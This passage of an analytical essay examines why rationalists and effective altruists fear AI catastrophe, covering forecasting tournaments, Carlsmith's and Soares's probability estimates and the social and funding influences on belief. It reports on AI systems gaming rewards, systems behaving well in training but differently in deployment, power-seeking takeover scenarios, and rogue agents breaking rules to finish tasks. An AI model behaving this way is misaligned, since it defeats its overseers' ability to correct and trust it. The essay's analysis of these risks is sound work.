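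Estimates on Metaculus, a public forecasting site that Alexander describes as especially popular with rationalists, fell in between. In the summer of 2022, the site's users put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 6%. By the time he wrote about the tournament a year later, they had raised it to 15%.

### Who has predicted AI better?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range forecasts had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

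| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The olympiad result was 3.7 times as probable on the experts' view of AI as on the superforecasters', so by Bayes' rule it should shift an undecided observer towards the experts about as strongly as the deceptive AI in the earlier example. The same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so their combined ratio must be much smaller than the 65 or so that independent results would give.

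The experts were more accurate about AI, but across all subjects the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, especially the experts. They forecast a price of $3.50 per kilogram for hydrogen made with renewable electricity, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but the actual price in 2024 was $7.50. The experts seem to have expected technology in general to progress quickly, which made their forecasts better on AI but worse on hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but they could not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

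Participants who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided little evidence about whose long-range estimates to trust. Accurate forecasts of AI benchmarks would not settle the dispute over AI either, because most participants already expected human-level AI by 2100. After the tournament, the organisers asked how likely extinction by 2100 would be if such AI arrived by 2070. Superforecasters answered 1% and experts 6%. Most of the gap remained when both groups assumed this AI would arrive, so they disagree mainly about what happens once it exists.

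The institute asked some of the forecasters again in May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out, and most kept their estimates.

The rationalists' early record of predictions is not impressive. Yudkowsky disowned his early optimism about superintelligence, and some teams in the tournament cited his past predictions as a reason to doubt him. Others pointed to the futurist Ray Kurzweil and to decades of promises from AI researchers. Members of Samotsvety have a much better record, and Alexander has singled the team out for strong results in his annual forecasting contest. But their successes, like the superforecasters', are on questions that resolve within a few years.

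### Do the numbers mean anything?

Insurers estimate the probability of a house fire from records of past fires, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics. Neither method works for AI catastrophe. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that AI has caused too few deaths to give a useful trend. Even if there were a trend, it would describe today's systems, while the worry is about future ones.

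Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe rest on judgement. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not act on them. They called such estimates "pseudo-quantification" because a figure such as 10% looks like a measurement but is speculation. They recommended that governments choose policies that do some good whether the risk turns out to be large or small.

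Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, concedes part of this in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He says researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. But he thinks officials who debate AI policy rely on forecasts anyway, usually without saying so. A senator who calls a hearing on extinction from AI has already assumed the risk is big enough to matter, and writing that assumption down lets others argue with it.

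Molly Hickman, who worked on the tournament and later at Metaculus, adds in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because anyone can check whose predictions about AI come true. This works well for benchmarks, but the tournament's results make the argument harder to apply to extinction, since forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions was unrelated to their beliefs about the long-range ones.

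Aryeh Englander pointed out a different weakness in a comment on the essay in the newsletter AI Snake Oil. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Englander asks how they can know whether a policy would raise or lower the risk if nobody can estimate it. Their scepticism about numbers gives them no reason to prefer either restricting AI development or leaving it unrestricted.

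Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on Astral Codex Ten, defends putting probabilities on all one-off events, from elections to a landing on Mars. It argues that a probability does not have to show how much the person giving it knows. Someone can give heads a 50% chance because they have tossed the coin a thousand times or because they know nothing about it. In either case they should accept the same bets on the next toss, and a listener learns more from "50%" than from "maybe". *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), from the podcast Doom Debates, makes the point more rudely and accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning.

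In the coin example, ten more tosses that all come up heads should change the mind of the person who knew nothing a great deal, and the other person's hardly at all. Critics worry that a listener who heard only "50%" could not tell which person was which. *King David's ‰* proposes writing ‰ after a number that expresses a belief and keeping % for measured frequencies. The blogger vmasrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, would drop the numbers and have people propose ideas, criticise them as hard as they can, and act on whichever survives. That is good advice for choosing between theories, but it doesn't help a donor decide how to divide money between malaria and AI when both causes have survived criticism.

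A p(doom) can show how worried someone is even if it is useless as a forecast. Someone who says 20% is almost certainly more worried than someone who answers the same question with 0.1%, and a comparison of effective altruists with other people needs only that difference. The critics' objection is stronger against grant-making, where effective altruists multiply the number by billions of lives. A grant-maker who uses the AI experts' 3% will value the same percentage cut in the risk about eight times as highly as one who uses the superforecasters' 0.38%, and no track record yet shows which estimate is more accurate.

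## Does trust in long arguments explain it?

Critics often complain that effective altruists and rationalists trust an argument however implausible its conclusion. A shopkeeper whose sums show that he took a billion pounds last week assumes he has made a mistake. These critics say that someone whose reasoning ends with AI killing everyone should assume the same, because every extra step in an argument is another chance to make a mistake.

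People who rely on the longest arguments tend to have a lower p(doom), but they should have the highest if trust in long arguments explained the worry. One of the most careful long versions of the argument ends with an estimate of about 5%, while MIRI's leaders put the risk above 90% unless governments act.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The long version of the argument is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the report that Samotsvety's forecasters discussed. Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, divided it into six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gave each premise a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the six gives the probability that they are all true.

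Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares thought Carlsmith's result was much too low. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* includes his own quick estimates for the same premises. The last column of the table shows the result if each of Carlsmith's estimates is lowered by 15 percentage points.

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Soares | Carlsmith minus 15 points |
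|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 85% | 50% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 100% | 65% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% | 25% |
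| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 50% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 95% | 25% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 80% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **69%** | **0.8%** |

In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. Fairly small increases in his probabilities for the premises would double his original estimate, such as raising each 65% to 75%, the 80% to 92% and each 40% to 46%. His own low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood".

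Adding a premise never raises the product of the premises' probabilities. Someone who gives each of the six premises 90% gets only 53% for all of them together (0.9⁶). To reach MIRI's 90% this way, they would have to give the premises more than 98% on average. So an argument's length alone can't explain a high p(doom), at least among people who multiply the probabilities.

Many people don't multiply the probabilities of an argument's premises. A reader who finds a premise 80% likely may treat it as settled before going on to the next, and after six such premises feel about 80% sure of the conclusion, when the right figure is 26%. This is the most plausible way for a long argument to create too much worry, and writing down the probabilities is a good defence against it.

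The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of extinction at only 1% even if human-level AI arrived by 2070, which is much how sensible people should respond, according to the complaint. They may have suspected a hidden error in the argument or had specific doubts about its later steps.

Carlsmith had suspicions of both kinds. He wrote that his scenario felt like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He tried to allow for this in his numbers, but could only do so roughly.

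### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks that multiplying like this often misleads people in the other direction, a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination could fail, though Trump went on to win it. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes and disputes Yudkowsky's explanation.

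According to Yudkowsky, forecasters underestimate how much they would learn from the early stages. If Trump had survived four of the six stages, he was probably a much stronger candidate than he had seemed, so his chances in the other two were better. People tend to give each stage a middling probability, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by listing more stages. Forecasters also forget that there may be several ways to reach the same result.

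The first of these errors can be large. Suppose catastrophe requires six steps, and the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. Each step has an 80% chance in a careless world and a 20% chance in a careful one. Anyone who doesn't know which world they live in should give each step on its own a 50% chance, and multiplying those figures gives 1.6%. But the true chance of all six is 13%, because the same carelessness makes every step more likely. Nearly all of that 13% comes from the careless world.

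A writer who tries to look reasonably uncertain by giving each step of an argument about 50% will get about 1.6% from six steps and 12.5% from three, whatever the subject. Soares suspected that something like this had happened to Carlsmith, whose estimate of 5% falls between the two.

There are two rough tests of this suspicion. Carlsmith had also put the argument into three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product was still about 5%. This is weak evidence, because he had got used to the longer version and tried to keep his answers consistent. Soares's answers are more useful. He got 77% from the three premises and 69% from the six, so doubling the number of steps lowered his estimate by only eight points. He blamed the fallacy for that drop, but it is much smaller than the 64-point gap between his six-premise estimate and Carlsmith's.

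Most of that gap comes from two premises. Soares is far more confident than Carlsmith that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and that people will fail to stop the dangerous ones. Those two differences alone make his answer more than five times as high.

Kaufman had a personal interest in the dispute. He had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) would work, and Yudkowsky had called the estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability depend on the earlier steps, and that he could find only one likely route to revival. He added that people routinely use the method to predict what share of potential customers will buy something, and that it works much better than guessing the overall share directly. That is a fair defence,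 but a company can check its prediction against its sales a month later, which nobody can do with an estimate of AI catastrophe.

### Many routes to catastrophe, or many to survival

Carlsmith's 5% covers a single broad route to catastrophe. It excludes cases where a company releases a dangerous system by accident, or where scientists without much incentive to build one do so out of curiosity. Carlsmith agreed that his figure was a lower bound, but thought such cases added only a percentage point or two.

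Many small risks can add up to a large one. Five independent routes with a 5% chance each would give a 23% chance of catastrophe. But the routes to AI catastrophe are not independent, because nearly all of them require someone to build very capable AI first. If the chance that anyone can do so by 2070 is 65%, as Carlsmith thought, then listing more routes cannot raise the total risk by then much above 65%.

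In an appendix, Carlsmith also restated his argument as a list of ways humanity could avoid this catastrophe. Powerful AI might prove infeasible, people might have little reason to build it, safe AI might not be much harder to build than unsafe AI, and so on. Any one of these would be enough, and together they give humanity about a 95% chance of survival.

Soares objected that this framing assumes what it should prove. He gave an example argument in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is pretty easy, and researchers are competent and take it seriously. Assigning these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gives humanity a 22.5% chance of surviving. The numbers were not his own estimates, but the example shows that multiplying cautious-looking, middling probabilities can produce a high p(doom) as easily as a low one.

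Carlsmith answered that people might well survive without having all three, which would make the chance of survival much higher. If humanity is certain to survive with all three and has a 50% chance when at least one is missing, its overall chance is 61%.

Carlsmith and Soares disagree about whether people will keep control of AI by default. Carlsmith asks how many things must go wrong before people lose control for good, while Soares asks how many must go right for them to keep it. Carlsmith's question will seem more natural to someone who thinks of AI as a technology like aviation, where engineers learned from crashes, and Soares's to someone who expects that people won't recover from the first serious failure. Neither view requires an unusual fondness for long arguments.

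### Words that change their meaning

Someone can multiply the probabilities of an argument's premises correctly and still miss a word that changes meaning from one premise to the next. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading case for AI catastrophe has a gap of this kind. The case relies on the idea that power helps with almost any goal, which philosophers call instrumental convergence.

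Thorstad thinks people use the term "instrumental convergence" for claims of very different strength. One is that power would help many agents achieve their goals, and a stronger one is that many agents will pursue it. An argument for existential catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Very few people who like money want to rule the world, and Thorstad points out that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

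"Misaligned" has the same problem. An AI system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, since it has a goal its makers didn't want. To be dangerous in the way the argument requires, it would have to care far too little about avoiding the disempowerment of humanity, or care so much about something else that it outweighed that harm.

A reader might be 90% sure that future AI systems will be misaligned, counting even a harmless preference for green tea, and 90% sure that misaligned systems would take over, thinking only of ruthless ones. Multiplying these estimates gives an 81% chance of takeover. If only a fifth of misaligned systems are ruthless, and the rest would not take over, the chance is about 16%. Each estimate is reasonable, but they use different meanings of "misaligned".

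Carlsmith takes some precautions against this. His third premise is about seeking power, which is narrower than misalignment in general, and he treats harmful power-seeking and complete disempowerment as separate steps. He also avoids relying on the word "intelligence". He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. This counters the common argument that a more intelligent AI would control our fate because humans control the fate of chimpanzees through greater intelligence. Thorstad's objection therefore damages short, popular versions of the argument more than it damages the six premises.

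Carlsmith and Soares may also have been estimating the behaviour of different machines. Soares said he was mostly thinking of the kind of AI he finds worrying, systems that can reason deeply enough to invent something like a deadly nanomachine, while Carlsmith's definition includes weaker systems. Soares acknowledged that this might account for some of their apparent disagreement, so it may explain part of the gap between 5% and 69%.

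### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Effective altruists and rationalists have argued for years about the habit of trusting long arguments. Karnofsky described it in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), about half a year before he accepted the case for worrying about AI. A sequence thinker builds a single model of a problem, makes a best guess at each step and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker looks at the problem from several perspectives and weights each by how robust it is, meaning how likely it is to survive further information and thought.

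Karnofsky's example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one whose research might improve the odds of space colonisation. The sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then marks the estimates down. For the research charity, he takes off 95% because the calculation is speculative, then 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts seem to prefer vaccination, and 95% because charities like the vaccination one have a better record. The research charity still wins if its original estimate was large enough, even though only 1/8,000 of it remains.

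The cluster thinker does the same calculation but gives the result only a little weight in favour of the research charity, because the estimate is so uncertain. Expert opinion, the quality of the organisation and the track record all favour vaccines, so the cluster thinker chooses vaccines. Under this rule, a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another has no more influence than a shaky argument that it is ten times as good. A cluster thinker would therefore refuse Pascal's mugger, however much he promised.

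GiveWell's essay recommends cluster thinking for decisions, since a sequence of reasoning can go badly wrong if one step is missing or has the wrong probability. It mentions Robin Hanson's case for signing up for cryonics, which rests on ten propositions he considers 50% to 80% likely. Multiplying those probabilities gives anything from 0.1% to 11%, and if the right probability for just one proposition were 1 in 100,000, the case would fail. Karnofsky also thought that stranger conclusions should have more robust support.

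But Karnofsky did not want people to give up sequence thinking. He thought it exposed assumptions and produced new ideas, and that the world probably had too little of it. He observed that sequence thinkers often ask naive questions about an unfamiliar subject but come to understand it more deeply, while cluster thinkers often start with reasonable beliefs and improve less with study. If he was right, a sceptical outsider and a worried rationalist could both be reasoning well given the time they have spent on AI.

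Karnofsky's own change of mind looks more like cluster thinking. Once he stopped believing that experts had a good reply to the argument, he stopped giving weight to an important perspective against it.

Hanson and Kaufman also fit poorly with the idea that a taste for long arguments leads people to fear AI. Hanson accepted a ten-step case for cryonics but not Yudkowsky's forecast about superintelligence. Kaufman, who had read and admired Yudkowsky's Sequences, multiplied his own estimates for cryonics and decided against it. People who share this taste can reach different conclusions, so something else must determine which arguments they accept.

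### Learned helplessness about arguments

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), Scott Alexander describes a friend in business who complained that he couldn't find recruits with the basic skill of believing arguments. Alexander was not sure people should want this skill. When he read fringe books about ancient history, he found the books, the rebuttals and the replies to the rebuttals equally convincing. He reasoned that if he would be convinced whichever side was right, his conviction was not evidence, and he should accept what most historians thought. The title refers to the learned helplessness of animals that stop trying to escape after repeated failure, though he thought giving up was sensible in his case.

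A reader who followed this advice in 2012 would probably have dismissed the Singularity Institute, since few AI experts supported it. But the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey has since put the risk at 10%, so someone who distrusts all clever arguments and defers to the field should now be worried. Their estimate would still be far below MIRI's.

These essays show that prominent members know the danger of following arguments too far, but not that ordinary members avoid it. The community may produce such warnings because its members are prone to this mistake. Researchers could test whether members are more prone to it than outsiders by giving both groups the same unfamiliar argument about a neutral subject, with an error hidden in it, and comparing how many accept the conclusion.

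### Does the 2025 book rest on evidence?

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has drawn the related complaint that its case for catastrophe rests entirely on argument, with no evidence. The title assumes that someone builds superintelligence. Under that assumption, Carlsmith's first two premises can be left out, and the rest give a risk of about 10% on his numbers and 81% on Soares's. The book's confidence therefore has to come from what it says about alignment and control.

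The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, complained that the book offers almost no empirical research for its argument. They have a commercial reason to reject its conclusion, but people closer to the authors had similar doubts. MacAskill and the editor Clara Collier criticised the book for doing too little to update the argument after a decade of progress in deep learning, the method behind modern AI.

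Other critics have engaged with the argument step by step. In his review, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog combined his own probabilities into an overall estimate, much as Carlsmith did. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, disagreed with the review but praised its seriousness. So at least some effective altruists who read the book were not ready to accept a startling conclusion just because each page sounded plausible.

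Much of the dispute is about an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, but humans came to want other things, and many now use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that training will likewise produce AI systems whose wants differ from their developers' aims. The Mechanize founders reply that developers have much finer control, because evolution can change only genes while training adjusts the whole network. That is true, but an automatic rule makes these adjustments, and developers do not know what most of them do.

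Carlsmith had made a better reply to the analogy before the book came out, in a discussion with Soares that a reader quotes beneath the comments on Carlsmith's report. He says that evolution was not trying to stop humans from wanting other things, whereas developers can watch for unwanted goals and change the training when they find them. The reader, who thought the question crucial, found plenty of worrying signs but no "slam dunk argument" that powerful AI systems would end up with the wrong goals.

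Defenders of the book say it is unreasonable to demand direct evidence, because the most dangerous behaviour may appear only in systems more capable than today's. Engineers can reasonably condemn a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge, but they have well-tested theories of how bridges behave, and nobody has one for superintelligence. If a theory predicts that AI systems will behave well until they are strong enough to take over, good behaviour today is hardly evidence against it. It isn't evidence for the theory either, since a safe system would behave the same way.

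### What experiments and incidents add

Experiments have already shown that AI systems can learn the wrong goal. Thorstad describes a system that was supposed to water tomatoes but was rewarded for reducing the number of dry ones in view, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system was trained to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it began to collect them and ignore the chests.

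Thorstad accepts that such failures will continue to some degree, but thinks none comes close to the kind of misalignment the argument depends on. Many of them involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand a good deal about what people want. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

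This shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan, which the tomato-watering system could not do. It is much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do if it could act on its plans. As Thorstad himself says, a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to tell them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as one precondition for catastrophe that some systems know whether they are in training or deployment. Such a system could behave well in training and differently afterwards.

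The rogue AI agents in the news in 2026 are more direct evidence than a chatbot's answer about an imaginary situation. They make it harder to believe that AI systems will do only what their developers intend. But an agent can break rules to finish a task without seeking power for any other purpose, and the damage was far below the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

Carlsmith's numbers show roughly how much further evidence could matter. If the first two premises became certain and his other estimates stayed the same, the risk would rise from 5% to 10%. If the third premise, about the difficulty of building safe systems, also became certain, the risk would rise to 25%. If AI systems then sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage, it would be 38%. Even after such a disaster, Carlsmith would have thought people would probably keep control.

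Carlsmith expected smaller failures to provoke a response, such as product recalls, new laws or international agreements, just as nuclear accidents led countries like the US to use less nuclear power. Soares expects governments and companies to waste any such warning. He argues that if governments can't even ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous and has few powerful backers, they are unlikely to stop an industry with huge profits at stake. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but thought a rogue AI that killed 50 million people could lead to worldwide research bans. Contained failures alone cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how governments and companies respond to them.

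## How much is due to recruitment, social ties and money?

Social ties probably explain much about how the fear of AI catastrophe spread within the two movements, but less about where it came from. If worried people joined and doubters left, the movements merely gathered people who would have worried anyway. But members may also have started worrying after they joined, because they found the argument convincing or people they trusted believed it.

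### The AI safety community as a subject of study

The fullest account of these social processes is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (First Monday, 2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. They argue that the overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one epistemic community, a network with shared values and ways of producing and judging knowledge.

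The term does not imply that the community is wrong. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applies it to AI researchers who campaign on issues such as military AI, and uses a standard definition that describes members as professionals with recognised expertise.

In an interview on the philosophy podcast Overthink (*Episode 101*), Ahmed says she and her colleagues began in 2022 by looking at who received money from the Future Fund. They then examined four parts of the community's life. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked, lists these as career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In related work, they asked people working on AI alignment what they do all day and how they know they are making progress. Ahmed found most of her interviewees "very earnest", and not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists.

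A student who wants to do good can read on the career advice website 80,000 Hours that AI risk is important, tractable and neglected, then browse vacancies at AI companies and in government. Ahmed noticed that recruits came mostly from a few subjects, such as computer science, mathematics and physics, and read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*. They post research on the forums without peer review, and others build on it quickly because they think the problem is urgent.

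Forecasts and surveys turn the worry into numbers that outsiders can repeat. Ahmed told Overthink that the community has its own polling organisations, whose statistics go to journalists and policymakers. Justin Hendrix, who hosted a podcast discussion with Ahmed, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), said that Senator Chuck Schumer went round the room at one of the US Senate's forums on AI and asked people for their p(doom). Even guests who had never thought about AI in those terms would have had to come up with a number.

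Research papers make the worry look like an ordinary technical field, and students then ask their universities for courses in it. Ahmed complains that this community defines safety so loosely that measurable success is hard to point to. If she is right, researchers could work on the problem for years without getting a result that would make them more or less worried.

Prizes bring in people who would not otherwise have thought about the subject. In 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work on its basic assumptions about AI. Even entrants who wanted to prove the fund wrong had to spend weeks on its questions.

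These are good descriptions of how a belief can spread and become established, but they would apply equally well to true and false beliefs. Cancer researchers also have fellowships, forecasts, journals and prizes. Ahmed and her colleagues did not measure what people believed before and after joining, so we cannot tell from their study how many members the community persuaded and how many were already worried when they joined.

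Researchers' choice of whom to study may also have made the community look more uniform than it is. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes Ahmed and colleagues' description of AI safety practitioners as people generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events", and argues that the field should not be defined by catastrophe. Researchers who identify a community partly by its concern with catastrophe will find that its members share that concern.

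Ahmed is also a critic of the movement. In the discussion with Hendrix, she advised policymakers against "giving into the manufactured urgency of AI safety". But she thinks some of the community's work has value, including technical fixes such as watermarks that identify AI-written text.

### Joining, changing one's mind and leaving

Members have a strong incentive to recruit. *Now What?*, a LessWrong post for people who want to build the field, describes the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" that someone who recruits two people like themselves has doubled their impact. The post accepts this up to a point, but warns that if everyone recruited, nobody would do the research.

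Ahmed cites a less friendly account of recruitment by Mollie Gleiberman, a graduate student who distinguishes "public EA" from "core EA". In her account, newcomers join for causes that most people find reasonable, such as animal welfare, and then meet the stranger ideas about AI at the movement's core. That would help explain why, in the 2024 EA Survey, highly engaged members wanted to give more to longtermist causes than less engaged members did. But the core is not secret. 80,000 Hours has announced that it concentrates on AI, and its job board reflects this.

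Some evidence suggests that training moves people into the field. According to the title of a 2024 post listed in the collection *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding*, the share of people from a 2022 alignment course who were working on AI safety had risen from 5% to 37%. That is a large change in jobs, but it doesn't show that the course made people more worried. People who sign up for a course on alignment are probably worried, or at least curious, before it starts, and some would have found such work without it.

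If doubters are more likely to leave, engaged members could end up more worried about AI than less engaged ones even if nobody ever changed their mind. Someone who compared new members with old ones would then wrongly think the movement had persuaded many people. Suppose 1,000 people join a movement and 300 of them fear AI. Each year, 10% of the worried members and 20% of the others leave. After five years, 177 worried members and 229 others remain, so the worried share has grown from 30% to 44%. After ten years it is 58%.

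The real movement differs somewhat from this example. The EA Survey's analysts found that the year people joined made little difference to their priorities once engagement was taken into account. But doubters may become less involved instead of leaving, and adjusting for engagement would then hide the effect of their withdrawal. The survey also misses most people who have left. Émile Torres, now one of the movement's harshest critics, told Hendrix about spending ten years in these circles, working largely on AI safety.

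Some doubters stay for the friendships. In 2019 Ahmed was already meeting people in EA-branded clothes who told her they didn't really identify as effective altruists and just liked the community. Their presence makes the movement's opinions more varied, though they may not argue very hard against beliefs their friends care about.

Employers can select for belief too. After several people from one organisation turned up at a newly announced startup, the forum user casebash argued in *casebash's Shortform* that groups which forecast AI progress or test AI systems should be more careful about whom they hire. Safety groups understandably don't want to train their future opponents. But if they hire only people who share their worry, their forecasts will be weaker evidence, because they will have excluded sceptics who might have disagreed.

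I think recruitment, social ties and money all contribute, but we can't tell from existing surveys how much each one does. Contact with the community can change minds, as Karnofsky's case shows, though he took about eight years to change his.

### Why twenty opinions can count as two

Deference is often sensible, because a person with a full-time job cannot investigate malaria, pandemics and AI from scratch and will usually do better by trusting someone who has. It becomes a problem when others count the deferring person's opinion as additional evidence.

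Suppose 20 people each estimate the chance of AI catastrophe, and a typical estimate is wrong by 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the high and low ones will partly cancel, and the average will typically be wrong by only about 2.2 points (10 ÷ √20). But if half of the variation in each person's error came from a source they all shared, such as a book they had all read, the errors would have a correlation of 0.5, and averaging would reduce only the part they didn't share.

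When every pair of opinions has the same correlation r, n opinions are worth this many independent ones:

effective number of opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty opinions with a correlation of 0.5 are only as informative as about 1.9 independent ones (20 ÷ 10.5). Their average is typically wrong by about 7.2 points, much as it would be with two independent people. Adding more people of the same kind hardly helps, since even 1,000 of them would be slightly less informative than two independent people. If the correlation were only 0.1, the original 20 would be as informative as nearly seven.

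The estimate of one independent outsider who has thought about the question equally well should therefore get about a third of the total weight (1 ÷ 2.9). A simple average of all 21 people would give it less than a twentieth.

Nobody has measured the correlation for p(doom). Members of these movements don't simply copy one another's numbers, since estimates within Samotsvety alone ran from 3% to 91.5%. But the same mistaken assumption could make everyone's estimate 20 points too high without narrowing that range. Agreement is harmless when it comes from the same good evidence, because the formula is about shared mistakes.

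AE Studio found that effective altruists overestimate how highly other members rate existential risks such as AI, which is one reason to suspect a good deal of deference. A newcomer who adopted what seemed to be the general opinion would end up with a view more extreme than the true average. After attending an EA conference in London, the forum user JWS wrote in *JWS's Quick takes* (2024) that the case for AI's overwhelming importance had been "under-argued for and under-scrutinised". This is one person's impression, but it is what we would expect if many attendees had taken the case on trust.

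Sceptics' opinions can also be correlated. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, as saying that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Few of those academics had studied the question closely, and many probably picked up the attitude from colleagues, so the opinions of twenty sceptical professors might provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones.

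### Who was looking for arguments against the worry?

People who evaluate arguments carefully can still reach wrong conclusions if they hear a biased selection of arguments. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, raised this problem in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023). He pointed out that a small community of intelligent people had spent a great deal of time looking for arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no community had put comparable effort into looking for arguments that it is not. He still considered the risk important, but he objected to people treating catastrophe as nearly certain.

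Suppose there are 50 plausible arguments on each side of a question, and each takes a year of work to find. If believers put in 30 years of work and doubters three, a careful reader will meet 30 arguments for the belief and three against it, although neither side is better supported. If somebody would have found an argument whether or not AI was dangerous, its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1, so hearing it should hardly change anyone's estimate. Karnofsky's failure to find good rebuttals should also change it very little if almost nobody had been trying to write them.

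Researchers can reasonably look for arguments on only one side once a theory has been tested so thoroughly that most people have stopped looking for alternatives. Few geologists look for arguments that the continents stand still, and this doesn't make the evidence that they move suspect. A defender of the worry can say that effort on AI catastrophe is one-sided for the same reason, but the idea had not been tested that thoroughly when the first institutes devoted to it began their work.

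A better reply is that the believers offered people money to prove them wrong. The Future Fund announced a contest to expose its assumptions to scrutiny and named a panel of superforecasters to judge some of the prizes. FTX, the fund's backer, went bankrupt before the contest closed, and the fund's team resigned, which made it very unlikely that the prizes would be paid. Open Philanthropy then ran its own contest, which drew 135 entries. Six winners shared $225,000, according to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

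Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters judged extinction from AI very unlikely. Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research. A funder that only wanted support for its own views would not have rewarded that report.

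These payments show good faith but do not make the search balanced. A contest lasting a few months is a poor substitute for people who spend their careers on the opposing case, as MIRI's researchers have spent theirs on the case for danger. Critics like Thorstad have done some of this work since. AI companies and their investors now also have the money and a strong motive to find rebuttals. Sempere's point therefore weakens beliefs that people formed before about 2023 more than those they form today.

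### Did money create the belief or follow it?

Most of the independent money for AI safety seems to come from donors with ties to effective altruism. The largest known funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Transformer reports that it has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to non-profits, universities, individual researchers and others working on "navigating transformative AI". Transformer's writer concludes that effective altruists dominate the funding of AI safety but account for only a small part of work on global health or animal welfare. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, though the publication still ran a critical article.

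Coefficient Giving's share of all AI safety funding is much harder to calculate, because it depends on whether the total includes the safety teams inside AI companies. If other donors and governments gave $100 million over the same period, its share would be 67%. If company safety teams cost another $600 million, including them would lower its share to 23%. Both sums are invented, but they show why honest estimates could differ widely.

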